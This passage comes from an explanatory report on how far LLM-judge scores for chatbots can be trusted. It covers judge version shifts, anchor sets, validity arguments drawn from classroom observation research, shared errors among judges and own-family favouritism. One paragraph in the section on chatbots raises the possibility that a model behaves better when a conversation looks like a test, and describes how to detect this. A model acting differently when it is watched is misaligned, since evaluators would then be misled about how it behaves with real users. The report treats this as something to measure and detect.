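| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

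All five changes were larger than chance could plausibly have produced. They had no consistent direction, even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient with one version change and much harsher with the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its average would have fallen by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if its pupils wrote equally well in both years.

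Sunkavalli wrongly predicted that severity would change while agreement with human scores stayed the same, so that developers who monitored agreement would notice nothing. Weighted kappa changed measurably in four of the five pairs. It fell by about .11 with Sonnet 4.6 and rose by about .15 with Nova 2 Lite, which corrected much of its predecessor's harshness. But monitoring correlation would have been a poor way to detect changes in severity. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from .51 to .53, while the average score fell by 133 points.

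Rescoring a fixed set of essays detects such changes directly. Sunkavalli simulated a monitor in which each version scores the same essays three times and a paired t-test compares the averages. With 20 essays, the monitor detected four of the five shifts at least 86 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm in about one in 20 checks. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions required about 100 essays.

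The difference between two versions' scores varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair. Even at 47, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 47/√20, or 10.5 points, so a shift of 19 points is less than two standard errors and easy to miss. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the same shift is about four standard errors. A developer should therefore decide how small a shift would matter before choosing the size of the anchor set.

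After detecting a shift, the developer can calculate a separate correction for each version. With 100 human-scored essays, this removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average, although the error in any one case could be as much as 13 points either way.

Sunkavalli also had every judge score 12 fixed essays at temperature zero at the start, middle and end of data collection, to catch unannounced changes. Partway through, Sonnet 4 became unavailable for all 12 because the provider had closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's, and it never scored the English essays. A developer who loses access to an old judge can no longer compare it with the new one on fresh cases, so it is safest to run both for a while before the old one is withdrawn.

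All the judges ran on one hosted platform, so differences in the five comparisons could come from the serving software as well as the model weights. The audit cannot show how much each contributed.

### A moved origin, a changed order and lost resolution

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can keep the exact files. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three such upgrades, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The judges scored research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, whose flaws human reviewers had already identified. Proposals are very different from conversations, but the ways a judge can change should be similar.

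Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of one criterion and each w is the weight that criterion gets. The offset b raises or lowers every case, and g converts the total into a score on the scale. Upgrading the judge can change any of these.

If only b changes, the judge becomes harsher or more lenient but keeps the cases in the same order. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin, and a developer can correct it by adjusting the scores.

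If the weights change, the ranking of conversations may change too. Suppose conversation A deserves a 6 for warmth and a 2 for responsiveness, and conversation B deserves a 4 and a 5. A judge that gives warmth a weight of .7 and responsiveness .3 scores them 4.8 and 4.3, so A wins. With the weights reversed, the scores are 3.2 and 4.7, and B wins. Adding points to the old scores or stretching their scale would keep A ahead, so the developer has to rescore the old conversations.

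If g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost every case the same score, and no adjustment can recover differences that the scores no longer contain.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Rank correlation, old with new | Rank correlation on a second run (old; new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | .61 | .70; .68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD harsher | 0.11 SD harsher | .51 | .70; .82 |
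| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | .18 | .34; .76 |

The second-to-last column can only be interpreted alongside the last one, because a judge's scores vary between runs. An upgrade has changed the order only to the extent that the old and new versions agree less with each other than each agrees with itself. By this standard, Qwen's upgrade changed the order slightly and mainly shifted its scores as a whole. An adjustment based on 40 or more ordinary proposals typically removed at least three-quarters of Qwen's average shift.

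Gemma's average score shifted only slightly between versions, but its scores for weak and strong proposals changed much more. Zhang and Yang divided the proposals into thirds by the human reviewers' overall scores. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. They treat this reversal as a sign that the ranking changed, but it is not conclusive, since a judge that only used more of the scale would also be harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The rank correlations are better evidence. The new ranking was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4 matched the reviewers' judgements of soundness best of the six models, with a correlation of .59 against .29 to .35 for the others. However, even when a new judge is more accurate, comparisons with the old judge's scores can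 be meaningless.

The Mistral upgrade produced the most serious failure. The new version gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects separated sound from flawed proposals better than the old version's did, so a developer who read a sample of the justifications would have found nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread, but the scores still varied at least 42 per cent less than the old version's.

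Zhang and Yang also report that this upgrade replaced 59 per cent of the proposals ranked in the top 30 per cent. That figure is unreliable, because their later repeat measurements imply a turnover of about 34 per cent, and when most pairs of proposals are tied, the top group depends heavily on how the researchers break the ties. The old version was also so inconsistent that rerunning it replaced 38 per cent of its top group.

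A newer model might score differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same background facts about each proposal. The gap between the versions' scores hardly changed, and irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect. But the background facts covered few of the proposals' flaws, so expert notes on those flaws might have brought the scores closer together.

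### Checking a new judge before using it

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on anchor cases, some sound and some flawed. A developer should reject the new judge if more than half its scores are identical or if it barely separates the sound cases from the flawed ones. If the old and new judges' rankings of the anchors differ more from each other than either judge's rankings differ between two runs, the developer should rescore old cases or keep the old judge. If the rankings hold but the judges disagree on more than 10 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions, adjusting the scores should be enough.

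About 24 anchors were usually enough for judges that still used the scale properly, as long as the set was chosen to include both good and bad cases. When Zhang and Yang drew only eight anchors at random, 62 per cent of the draws lacked the cases needed to test whether the judge could tell good from bad.

They chose the thresholds after seeing results from the three upgrades, then tried them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the larger of two DeepSeek models was 0.42 more lenient than the smaller. Both differences met the rule's criteria for adjusting the scores.

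But the rule they had set for those tests had no threshold for changes in rank order. On the anchors, the two GPT versions' scores had a rank correlation of .85 with each other, compared with .89 and .92 between each version's own repeated scorings. The full procedure would therefore have required rescoring. Because it makes no allowance for chance in this comparison, it may require rescoring after almost any upgrade. This is tolerable when rescoring is cheap, as it usually is with text conversations.

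### Upgrading a chatbot and its judge together

Suppose a developer has an LLM judge score 500 conversations a month for responsiveness, from 1 to 7. The scores have a standard deviation of one point, and the March average is 4.8. In April the developer upgrades both the chatbot and the judge. The new judge is 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, about the size of the Qwen shift, and the new chatbot is no more responsive than the old one. The April average is 5.1, so the monthly report shows an improvement of 0.3 points.

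A significance test makes the mistake more convincing. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/500 + 1/500), or .063. The rise in scores is almost five times that, so it is real, but it happened only because the judge changed.

Fortunately, the developer kept the March conversations and still has access to the old judge. Each judge scores both sets.

| | Old judge | New judge |
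|---|---|---|
| March conversations, old chatbot | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| April conversations, new chatbot | 4.8 | 5.1 |

The monthly report compared the old judge's 4.8 for March with the new judge's 5.1 for April. On the same conversations, the new judge scores 0.3 points higher than the old one, which accounts for the whole difference. Each judge gives the two chatbots the same average, so neither judge's scores show an improvement.

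The developer does not need to rescore everything. If the difference between the judges' scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 across conversations, 100 conversations give a standard error of 0.07, small enough to detect a shift of 0.3. Even if the provider had withdrawn the old judge, rescoring the March conversations with the new one would show that both chatbots average 5.1.

The old judge is still worth keeping, because the two judges may disagree about the chatbots. If the new judge had given the old and new chatbots averages of 5.1 and 5.4 while the old judge gave both 4.8, the new chatbot might be better in a way that only the new judge detects, or it might have a style that the new judge overrates. Human experts would have to score some conversations from each month to find out which.

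The same shift can hide a decline. If the new chatbot were 0.3 points less responsive, the monthly report would show 4.8 in both months and nobody would investigate. Rescoring would not correct for a change in users between March and April, so the developer should compare similar kinds of conversation from each month or give both chatbots the same opening messages.

### When an anchor set misleads

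A developer could rescore a permanent anchor set instead of saving each month's conversations. This costs less, and the anchors already have master scores. But scores on the anchors may not shift by the same amount as scores on ordinary cases. The shift from Gemma's upgrade looked almost three times as large on the anchors as on other proposals, while the shift from the GPT upgrade looked smaller on the anchors, at 0.45 standard deviations against 0.73 on other proposals.

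Those figures somewhat overstate or understate the mismatch, because Zhang and Yang divided each shift by the standard deviation of its own set of cases. Comparing pass-or-fail decisions avoids this problem. The two GPT versions disagreed on 12.5 per cent of the anchors but 33 per cent of the other proposals. Using the anchors to adjust the scores reduced disagreement on the other proposals to 19 per cent, which was still higher than the unadjusted rate for the anchors.

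When a judge's severity depends on the quality of the case, the mix of weak and strong cases in the anchor set affects how much the judge appears to have changed. With Gemma's shifts, an anchor set with equal numbers of weak, middling and strong cases would make the new judge look 0.06 standard deviations harsher. If half the anchors were weak and the rest evenly divided, it would look 0.24 harsher. If half were strong, it would look slightly more lenient. Each set would lead to a different correction, even though the scores in all three were accurate.

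A correction can be worse than none when its anchors cover too little of the scale. Gemma 3 scored every anchor between 6 and 8. Zhang and Yang fitted a line to 24 of these scores to predict Gemma 4's, but the line was far too steep outside that range. On other proposals, it increased the average gap from about 0.06 standard deviations to 0.74.

A permanent set can also become familiar to newer models. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29 per cent of the proposals well enough to supply their titles, compared with 12 per cent for Qwen 3.5, and the shift between versions was larger on the recognised proposals. Those proposals were also older and better, so familiarity may not explain the larger shift. A developer would still be wise to add some recent conversations at each check and keep enough old ones to compare with earlier results.

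A judge can also lose resolution on one kind of text and not another. When Zhang and Yang gave the Mistral judges computer code to review, the new version easily separated good code from bad, although it had given nearly all the research proposals the same score. Separate anchors for users in distress would therefore help detect such a failure, as well as correct the judge's severity.

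## Whether the scores measure what matters

Raters can agree with one another, match the master scores and stay consistent for years, yet produce scores that are useless for their intended purpose. A school district wants to know which classrooms help children learn, and a developer wants to know whether its chatbot helps users. Rubric scores can be used to find this out only if several assumptions hold, and the usual checks on raters test only some of them.

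### The validity argument

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed treating validity as an argument. The people who use a score set out every assumption that links the observation to the decision, then look for evidence for and against each one. Hill (2012), in *Validating Arguments for Observational Instruments*, contrasted this approach with simply correlating teachers' scores and their pupils' test gains, which covers only part of the argument.

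Bell, Gitomer and colleagues (2012), in *An Argument Approach to Observation Protocol Validity*, applied Kane's approach to the secondary-school version of CLASS, using data from 82 algebra classrooms. They drew on observation scores, generalizability studies, pupils' achievement, and measures of what teachers knew and believed. The argument has four steps, or inferences.

| Inference | What it assumes | How it can fail although raters agree |
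|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from behaviour to score | The score captures what happened in the lesson | All the raters mistake a cheerful voice for warmth |
| Generalization: from observed lessons to usual teaching | The observed lessons are typical | All the raters watch the one lesson that the teacher rehearsed |
| Extrapolation: from score to intended quality | Higher scores go with teaching that helps children | Raters accurately score habits that make no difference to children |
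| Decision: from score to action | Acting on the score has the intended effect | Children do equally well just above and just below a cutoff |

*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, lists rater selection and training as evidence for the scoring inference and agreement between raters as evidence for generalization. Certification and agreement checks therefore support at most the first half of the argument, and the second half needs evidence from outside the scores.

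### Two teams in the same classrooms

The Louisiana preschool study by Vitiello and colleagues tested both generalization and extrapolation for CLASS. The two teams' scores correlated at .25 to .37 for matching domains and at .38 for the total score. The wider range of .19 to .40 also includes comparisons of different domains, such as one team's Emotional Support with the other's Instructional Support. Each team's scores came from a single day. If the teams were equally reliable and made independent errors, a correlation of .38 would mean that lasting features of the classroom accounted for only 38 per cent of the variance in a one-day score.

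Louisiana sorts preschools into four categories by their total scores. Local raters and the researchers' raters put 55 per cent of the classrooms in the same category, which Vitiello and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. But both teams rated most classrooms "Proficient", so chance would have produced 49 per cent agreement, and kappa works out at only .12. The local raters rated nine classrooms "Excellent" and the researchers' raters rated two, with none in common.

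Both teams' scores still predicted children's progress. The researchers tested 820 four-year-olds in autumn and spring on mathematics, literacy and executive function (skills such as attention and self-control). The table gives regression coefficients, which appear to be the extra progress, in standard deviations, for each additional point on the CLASS scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

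| CLASS score | Mathematics | Literacy | Executive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, local raters | .14* | .12* | .08 |
| Total, researchers' raters | .20* | .12* | .17* |
| Instructional Support, local raters | .11* | .08* | .05 |
| Instructional Support, researchers' raters | .02 | .01 | .02 |

Two sets of noisy scores can both predict an outcome, because random error weakens a relationship without removing it. The Instructional Support results are harder to explain. The researchers' raters agreed closely with one another (ICCs above .80), yet their scores in this domain were almost unrelated to children's progress. The local raters had less support and scored the domain about three-quarters of a point higher, but their scores predicted progress in mathematics and literacy.

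One possible explanation is a halo effect, in which the local raters' general impression of a classroom influenced their Instructional Support scores. Their domain scores correlated with one another at .65 to .82, compared with .48 to .68 for the researchers' raters. That general impression may have predicted progress better than a more careful score for the domain alone. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 85 classrooms. Vitiello and colleagues concluded that the total score may be the better measure for high-stakes ratings.

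### When the pupils affect the teacher's score

A teacher's score can also depend on which children are in the class. Delgado and Sartain (2026) analysed five years of ratings for nearly 11,000 teachers in Chicago in *Classroom Composition Affects Teacher Performance Ratings*. School principals and their deputies gave the ratings, using an adapted version of the Framework for Teaching rather than CLASS. Among teachers whose classes were in the lowest quarter for earlier test results, 40 per cent received ratings in the bottom quarter and 11 per cent received ratings in the top quarter.

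Schools might give those classes to weaker teachers, so Delgado and Sartain compared each teacher with herself in different years at the same school. When her class was one standard deviation higher on an index of earlier achievement and behaviour, her rating was about 0.07 standard deviations higher. The effect is small for one teacher in one year, but some teachers have harder classes every year. Delgado and Sartain estimated that adjusting ratings for these class differences would raise the average rank of Black teachers by about 8 percentile points relative to other teachers.

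The study leaves open whether the principals were biased or the teaching improved. Ratings for planning and professional responsibilities also rose with an easier class, by about 0.05 standard deviations, although most of that work happens outside lessons. A principal's good impression of the class may have spread to these ratings, or an easier class may have left the teacher more time to plan. If the principals were biased, the scoring inference fails. If the lessons were better, the scores were correct for those lessons but would be a misleading way to compare teachers' skill. Two principals watching the same lesson could agree perfectly in either case.

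### CLASS scores and children's progress

Teachstone, which sells CLASS, cites more than 200 studies in *CLASS® and Child Outcomes* (2024) as evidence that children make gains in settings with more effective interactions. The number of studies does not show how large the gains were or how many comparisons found no effect.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of a Measure of Staff/Child Interaction Quality* (Perlman, Falenchuk and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 35 studies of preschool children and pooled results from 19 of them. Only two of the 14 pooled correlations between classroom scores and child outcomes were statistically significant. Classroom Organization correlated at .06 with a pencil-tapping test of self-control, and Instructional Support correlated at .09 with social skills. With a correlation of .09, children in a classroom one standard deviation above average on Instructional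 Support would score, on average, at about the 54th percentile for social skills, compared with the 46th in a classroom one standard deviation below.

*Modernizing Measurement of Early Childhood Classroom Quality* (Gordon, 2019) reported even weaker results from national samples of Head Start children in 2009 and 2014. About 95 per cent of the associations between CLASS scores and children's outcomes were not statistically significant, roughly what chance alone would produce. The significant associations were small and differed between the two samples.

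Defenders of CLASS can reply that nobody should expect large correlations. All 14 pooled correlations were in the expected direction, and Perlman and colleagues found it encouraging to detect any association when so many other things affect a child's development. The correlations also have an upper limit. If classrooms accounted for a tenth of the variance in children's results, even a perfect measure of everything that matters in a classroom could not correlate with them above √.10, or about .32.

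Measurement error lowers the correlations further. If the studies' scores were as unreliable as the one-day scores in Louisiana, a correlation of .09 would rise to .09/√.38, or about .15, with error-free scores. *Examining Rater Effects on the Classroom Assessment Scoring System* largely ruled out differences in rater severity, so the remaining explanations for the low correlations include day-to-day variation and the possibility that CLASS misses much of what helps children learn.

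A later meta-analysis by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues is more favourable. It covers 24 studies and describes the correlations with language, mathematics and self-regulation as moderate, and those with literacy and social development as low. The results varied with the tests researchers used and with the level of economic and social development, which may explain part of the disagreement between reviews.

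CLASS probably measures something that helps children a little. That may be enough for comparing large groups of classrooms, but the scores are weak evidence about any one classroom.

### The dispute over Head Start cutoffs

Head Start uses CLASS scores in funding decisions, so the fourth inference matters there too. Mashburn (2017), in *Evaluating the Validity of Classroom Observations*, examined the assumptions behind these decisions and found limited evidence for many of them. The assumptions included that scores generalise beyond the observation, that they predict children's development and that the cutoffs mark a minimum standard of quality. According to Gordon's account of the analysis, most of the variance in scores came from the conditions of the observation, including who carried it out.

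The time of year may also affect scores. Healy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Measuring Classroom Quality for Accountability Purposes* that programmes are observed at different times in the school year. A programme visited in October may therefore have an advantage or disadvantage over one visited in March.

Such errors matter most when many programmes score near a cutoff. In a national sample from 2009, listed in the review by Perlman and colleagues, Head Start classrooms averaged 4.7 on Classroom Organization and 2.3 on Instructional Support, close to today's cutoffs of 5 and 2.5. A programme with a true average of 2.6 on Instructional Support and a standard error of 0.3 on its score has about a 37 per cent chance of scoring below 2.5 and having to compete for funding.

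Gordon also judged the size of the associations against the goal of preparing poorer children for school. In one survey, children from higher- and lower-income families differed by about one standard deviation on a vocabulary test. In the Head Start samples, a one-standard-deviation difference in Instructional Support was associated with a difference of only .03 to .04 standard deviations on the same test. This shows how little a programme's children might gain in vocabulary if its score rose from just below the cutoff to just above it. The comparison is harsh, though, since few people would expect slightly better preschool teaching to close the vocabulary gap between income groups by itself.

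The Office of Head Start defends its choice of CLASS in *Use of Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS®) in Head Start*. It says that the law called for an instrument of this kind, that the experts it consulted agreed CLASS fitted the requirement best, and that CLASS had more than ten years of research behind it. Teachstone responded to a 2016 federal evaluation of the funding system with *Working together to ensure all Head Start children have access*, which summarizes research on thousands of classrooms.

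These are reasonable arguments for choosing CLASS over another instrument, but they do not justify any particular cutoff. In *Head Start Designation Renewal System* (2020), the Office of Head Start refined how it uses the scores. A direct test of a cutoff would compare children's progress in programmes just above and just below it, then examine whether competition for funding led to better preschools.

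### Sixteen language models and the same lessons

If an LLM judge matched expert observers perfectly, its scores would have the same weaknesses as theirs. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, therefore compared language models' scores with pupils' progress as well as with expert ratings. They gave 16 models transcripts from fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in four American school districts. Trained observers had already scored videos of the lessons; 19 observers used CLASS and 63 used a rubric called Mathematical Quality of Instruction.

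Each model received three kinds of prompt: a basic one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with more detail from the rubric. The main analysis covered two items from CLASS (behaviour management and instructional dialogue) and two from the mathematics rubric (precision of mathematical language and the handling of pupils' mistakes).

Hardy and Kim measured pupils' progress with value-added estimates, which compare how much a teacher's pupils learned in a year with how much similar pupils would usually learn. They then checked whether, in pairs of lessons, the model gave the higher score to the lesson whose teacher had the higher value-added estimate. Their statistic, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Leaving ties aside, a tau of .10 means that 55 of every 100 pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0 means the model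 did no better than chance.

The models' scores agreed with one another considerably more than with the experts' scores. A model's scores on different items also rose and fell together more than the experts' scores did. Hardy and Kim concluded that the models relied on a shared general idea of good teaching and did not clearly separate the qualities that human observers learn to distinguish.

Models that matched the experts better did not match pupils' progress better, and often matched it worse. Some smaller or older models agreed less with the experts but matched pupils' progress slightly better. Hardy and Kim suspect that these models ignored the rubric and responded to superficial features that happened to go with higher gains. Asking a model to reason first made no measurable difference.

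Combining models, a common remedy for inconsistent judges, often made the results worse. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge, and also tried keeping only the lessons on which three models gave identical scores. For the handling of pupils' mistakes, the median tau with progress was about −.15 for individual models and −.28 for the weighted groups. At −.28, a group would put only about 36 of every 100 pairs of lessons in the right order. For behaviour management, the unanimous groups had taus below −.2.

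If the models' shared errors favour the wrong lessons, a group of models will be wrong more consistently than any one of its members.

Hardy and Kim also estimated how much a developer could gain by choosing a different model or prompt. They squared the difference between each standardised model score and the teacher's standardised value-added, then divided the variance of these squared errors among its sources. The table groups their median estimates, which do not add up to exactly 100 per cent.

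| Source of variation in the error | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | 7% |
| Choice of prompt | 2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 2% |
| Item, lesson, and the two together, across all models and prompts | 14% |
| Particular models or prompts on particular items or lessons | 42% |
| Everything else | 24% |

No model or prompt was consistently much better than the others. A developer who found a combination of model and prompt that worked well on a few lessons should not expect it to work well on the next few. However, the estimate for prompts is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 58 per cent, as expected with only three kinds of prompt.

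Hardy and Kim also suggest that much of the error comes from pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, which the models shared. The table gives only limited support for this, because errors that all the models made on the same items and lessons would appear mainly in the 14 per cent row. Much more of the variance came from particular models or prompts going wrong on particular material.

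The shared portion rose to about 45 per cent when Hardy and Kim took account of the direction of the errors and added three more items. But they compared all the models with the same value-added estimates, so a mistake in one of those estimates would make every model appear wrong in the same direction, as they acknowledge. The high correlations between the models' own scores are better evidence of a shared bias, because they don't depend on value-added estimates.

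Value-added estimates are also noisy, and they describe a whole year of teaching, while the models read transcripts of short parts of single lessons. The experts had video, yet their scores barely tracked pupils' progress, with taus of .02 to .12. Their ratings of how teachers handled mistakes also failed two of seven checks for a dependable link with progress. That item may therefore have been a poor test of any rater, including the weighted groups of models that did so badly on it.

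Random noise would normally pull tau towards 0, though, not make it consistently negative. After Hardy and Kim adjusted for class make-up, school and other influences, the average tau across all seven items was still about −.16. The models may have given higher scores for fluent talk or signs of participation that accompanied smaller gains in these classrooms. Newer models may do better, but a developer could not establish that by showing that they agree with one another, or even with experts.

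### Applying the argument to chatbots

The scoring inference is easier to defend for text chatbots than for classrooms because the transcript contains everything the chatbot showed the user. Several judges can still make the same mistake when scoring the transcript.

The scores generalize only if the scored conversations resemble the chatbot's ordinary ones. Evaluators often write test messages themselves or have another language model play the user. Real users may leave out important facts, change the subject or return the next day with a different account of the problem. Some users also make good work easier, as some classes did for the Chicago teachers, so a chatbot may seem more responsive merely because the test users explained clearly what they needed.

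Observation can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. A teacher who knows an observer is coming can prepare her best lesson, which is a good reason to make some visits unannounced, as Chicago's principals do. A language model may likewise respond more carefully when a conversation looks like a test. Extra raters would not reveal the problem, because they would all score the same unusual behaviour.

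A developer can look for this effect by scoring real conversations, with the users' permission, as well as test ones. Suppose the real conversations average 4.9 and the test ones 5.6. The chatbot may behave better when tested, or the real users may have harder problems. To tell which, the developer could give the chatbot the same opening messages twice, once as the users wrote them and once with signs of a test, such as a note that evaluators will read the reply. A higher score for the second set would show that the chatbot responds to those signs. Equal scores would be less informative, because the chatbot might have treated both sets as tests, or neither.

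Extrapolation is harder because developers have not settled what a good conversation should lead to. Education researchers argue about test scores, but at least many schools already record them. A chatbot's developer could choose the user's rating of the reply, whether the problem was solved, whether the user came back, or how the user was doing months later. These outcomes can conflict. The woman whose father is in hospital might rate the sympathetic reply highly even though it did not answer her question. A lonely user might return every day because the chatbot helps, or because talking to it has replaced seeing friends.

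The developer should choose the outcome before looking at the results, because with so many possible outcomes, one will probably correlate with the judge's scores by chance. The test may then be easier to run than it is in schools, since a developer can randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot and check whether the higher-scoring version leads to better outcomes. Large samples are also easier to get. Detecting a correlation as small as .06 with 80 per cent probability takes about 2,200 independent conversations, which is a large sample for a preschool study but a small one for a popular chatbot. Finding out how those users are doing months later would be much harder, and some would reasonably refuse to say.

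The decision inference depends on what the developer does with the score. If no chatbot may be released until it averages at least 5 for responsiveness, the developer needs evidence that users are better off with chatbots that pass. Such a rule could also weaken the link between scores and outcomes. CLASS scores had no consequences for Louisiana preschools in the year of the study, and Vitiello and colleagues warned that raters might feel more pressure to score generously once they did. Developers under pressure to pass might keep adjusting a chatbot until its replies fit the rubric, without making it any more useful. They would therefore need to check the link again after the rule took effect.

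## Judges that share a training lineage with the models they grade

A developer who doubts a judge's verdict can cheaply ask a second judge. Suppose both judges flag the same chatbot reply as harmful. The developer concludes that it probably is harmful, and that conclusion has three premises:

1. Each judge is right more often than wrong.
2. The judges' errors are independent, so when one judge is wrong about a reply, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it too.
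3. The two judges gave the same verdict.

The developer can see that the judges' verdicts match, and can test each judge's accuracy on cases with master scores. Developers usually assume without checking that the judges' errors are independent, although the conclusion they draw from matching verdicts depends heavily on that assumption.

If two judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 64 per cent of replies and both are wrong about 4 per cent. They therefore agree on 68 per cent of replies, and 94 per cent of their shared verdicts are correct. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of .56 among three leading models. With that correlation, both judges would be right about 73 per cent of replies and both wrong about 13 per cent. They would agree more often, on 86 per cent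 of replies, but only 85 per cent of their shared verdicts would be correct.

### Shared and private error

Scores on a scale have the same problem. A simple model divides each score into three parts:

score = T + C + P

T is the true quality of the conversation, C is the error that all the judges share, and P is the error that only this judge makes. For example, if all the judges overrate sympathetic openings, the extra points are part of C, and if only one judge underrates replies with bullet points, the lost points are part of P.

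Suppose T, C and P are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.5, so that scores have a variance of 2.5. Two judges share T and C, so their scores correlate at (1 + 1)/2.5, or .80. Only T reflects quality, so one judge's scores correlate with true quality at 1/√2.5, or .63. Averaging the scores of n judges reduces the variance of P to 0.5/n but leaves C unchanged, so the average correlates with true quality at 1/√(2 + 0.5/n). The last column of the table is for judges whose errors are just as large but entirely private.

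| Judges averaged | Correlation with true quality, mostly shared errors | Correlation with true quality, private errors only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .63 | .63 |
| 2 | .67 | .76 |
| 5 | .69 | .88 |
| Unlimited | .71 | 1.00 |

A correlation of .80 between judges would satisfy most developers. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge would correlate with true quality at √.80, or .89, but the actual figure is .63. The judges with private errors correlate with one another at only .40, yet five of them make a far better panel, so a developer who chose the panel with higher agreement would get the worse one.

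The dependability of .88 calculated earlier for five essay judges would be lower if the judges shared errors. Averaging can even make scores worse, as it may have done with Hardy and Kim's groups of models.

### Two judges and two chatbots

A judge can also give extra points to chatbots that share its lineage. Suppose two companies each build a chatbot and a judge on their own base model. Both judges rate the responsiveness of both chatbots' replies to the same users on a scale from 1 to 7.

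| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Judge B | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Each judge ranks its own company's chatbot first and scores it 0.5 points higher than the other judge does. The average own-family bonus is therefore 0.5 points.

The average bonus is more certain than either judge's bonus. If judge A is generally 0.3 points more lenient than judge B, then judge A gives chatbot A a bonus of only 0.2, while judge B gives chatbot B a bonus of 0.8. The table would also look the same if each judge lowered the rival chatbot's score instead of raising its own chatbot's score.

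With 0.5 taken off each own-family score, chatbot A averages 4.9 and chatbot B 4.8. But suppose human experts would give them 4.3 and 4.8, and both judges overrate chatbot A by 0.6 points because it opens every reply with sympathy. The two judges' scores for chatbot A would still differ by 0.5, and the table would be identical if chatbot A deserved 4.9. Adding twenty more judges with the same weakness would not reveal the error.

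### Principals who score their own teachers

School districts face similar favouritism when principals score their own staff. Ho and Kane (2013), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, asked 129 principals and fellow teachers in Hillsborough County, Florida, to score videos of lessons by 67 teachers on a four-point scale. Administrators scored their own teachers 0.1 points higher than administrators from other schools did, and 0.2 points higher than fellow teachers did.

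The comparison with other administrators is the better measure of favouritism. The remaining 0.1 points suggest that administrators are generally more lenient than fellow teachers. A difference of 0.1 points is roughly equivalent to giving a 3 instead of a 2 in one more of every ten scores, which is not trivial because the observers rarely used the top or bottom score.

Outside observers may also give more useful scores. *Classroom Observations*, an article from the American research organisation AIR, cites evidence that outside observers' scores better predict teachers' value-added results the following year. Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers with Classroom Observations* (2016) recommends that a trained observer from outside the school see each teacher at least once a year.

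The comparison with LLM judges is limited. A principal may score a teacher higher out of loyalty, or because of strengths that one lesson doesn't show. A judge that reads only a transcript has no outside knowledge of the chatbot. It may give more points to writing that resembles its own, in which case hiding the chatbot's name would not help.

Human observers can share errors too. Observers who all attended quiet, orderly schools might mistake silence for learning, and MET raters made some of the same mistakes on the same videos despite their training. But a district can recruit people with different backgrounds, and pupils or parents can object to what the profession takes for granted. A developer has only a few leading models to choose from, and they share much of their public training text.

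### Separating favour from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger version of the two-judge table, covering four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge scored its own answers, so any bias towards its own family was towards other models in that family.

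They describe the average support that judge j gives to family c as

support = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j,c)

Here μ is the overall average score, a(j) is how high or low the judge generally scores, and b(c) is how well the model family scores across all judges. The last term, γ(j,c), is the effect specific to that judge and family, including any bias towards models that share the judge's lineage.

Researchers often look for favouritism by comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families. This comparison mixes γ with b, because a better family deserves more support. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family. The table shows the results of both methods, with the missing figures for the common method calculated from their published averages.

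| Family | Own judge's support for it, minus that judge's support for other families | Own judge's support for it, minus other judges' support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | .160 | .076 |
| Gemma | .057 | .084 |
| Llama | .056 | .034 |
| Yi | −.004 | .076 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges show the same bias toward their own families when judges are compared on answers from the same family. The common method makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look fair because it doesn't account for how the judges as a whole rated the answers, with Qwen's highest and Yi's lowest.

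The average difference was 6.7 percentage points. This somewhat overstates how far a related judge differs from a neutral one, because the other judges also favoured their own families. Under the study's equations, the gap from a neutral judge would be three-quarters as large, or about 5 points. But the estimate may be too low, because the judges reversed 55 per cent of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted those verdicts as ties, which hid any favouritism in them.

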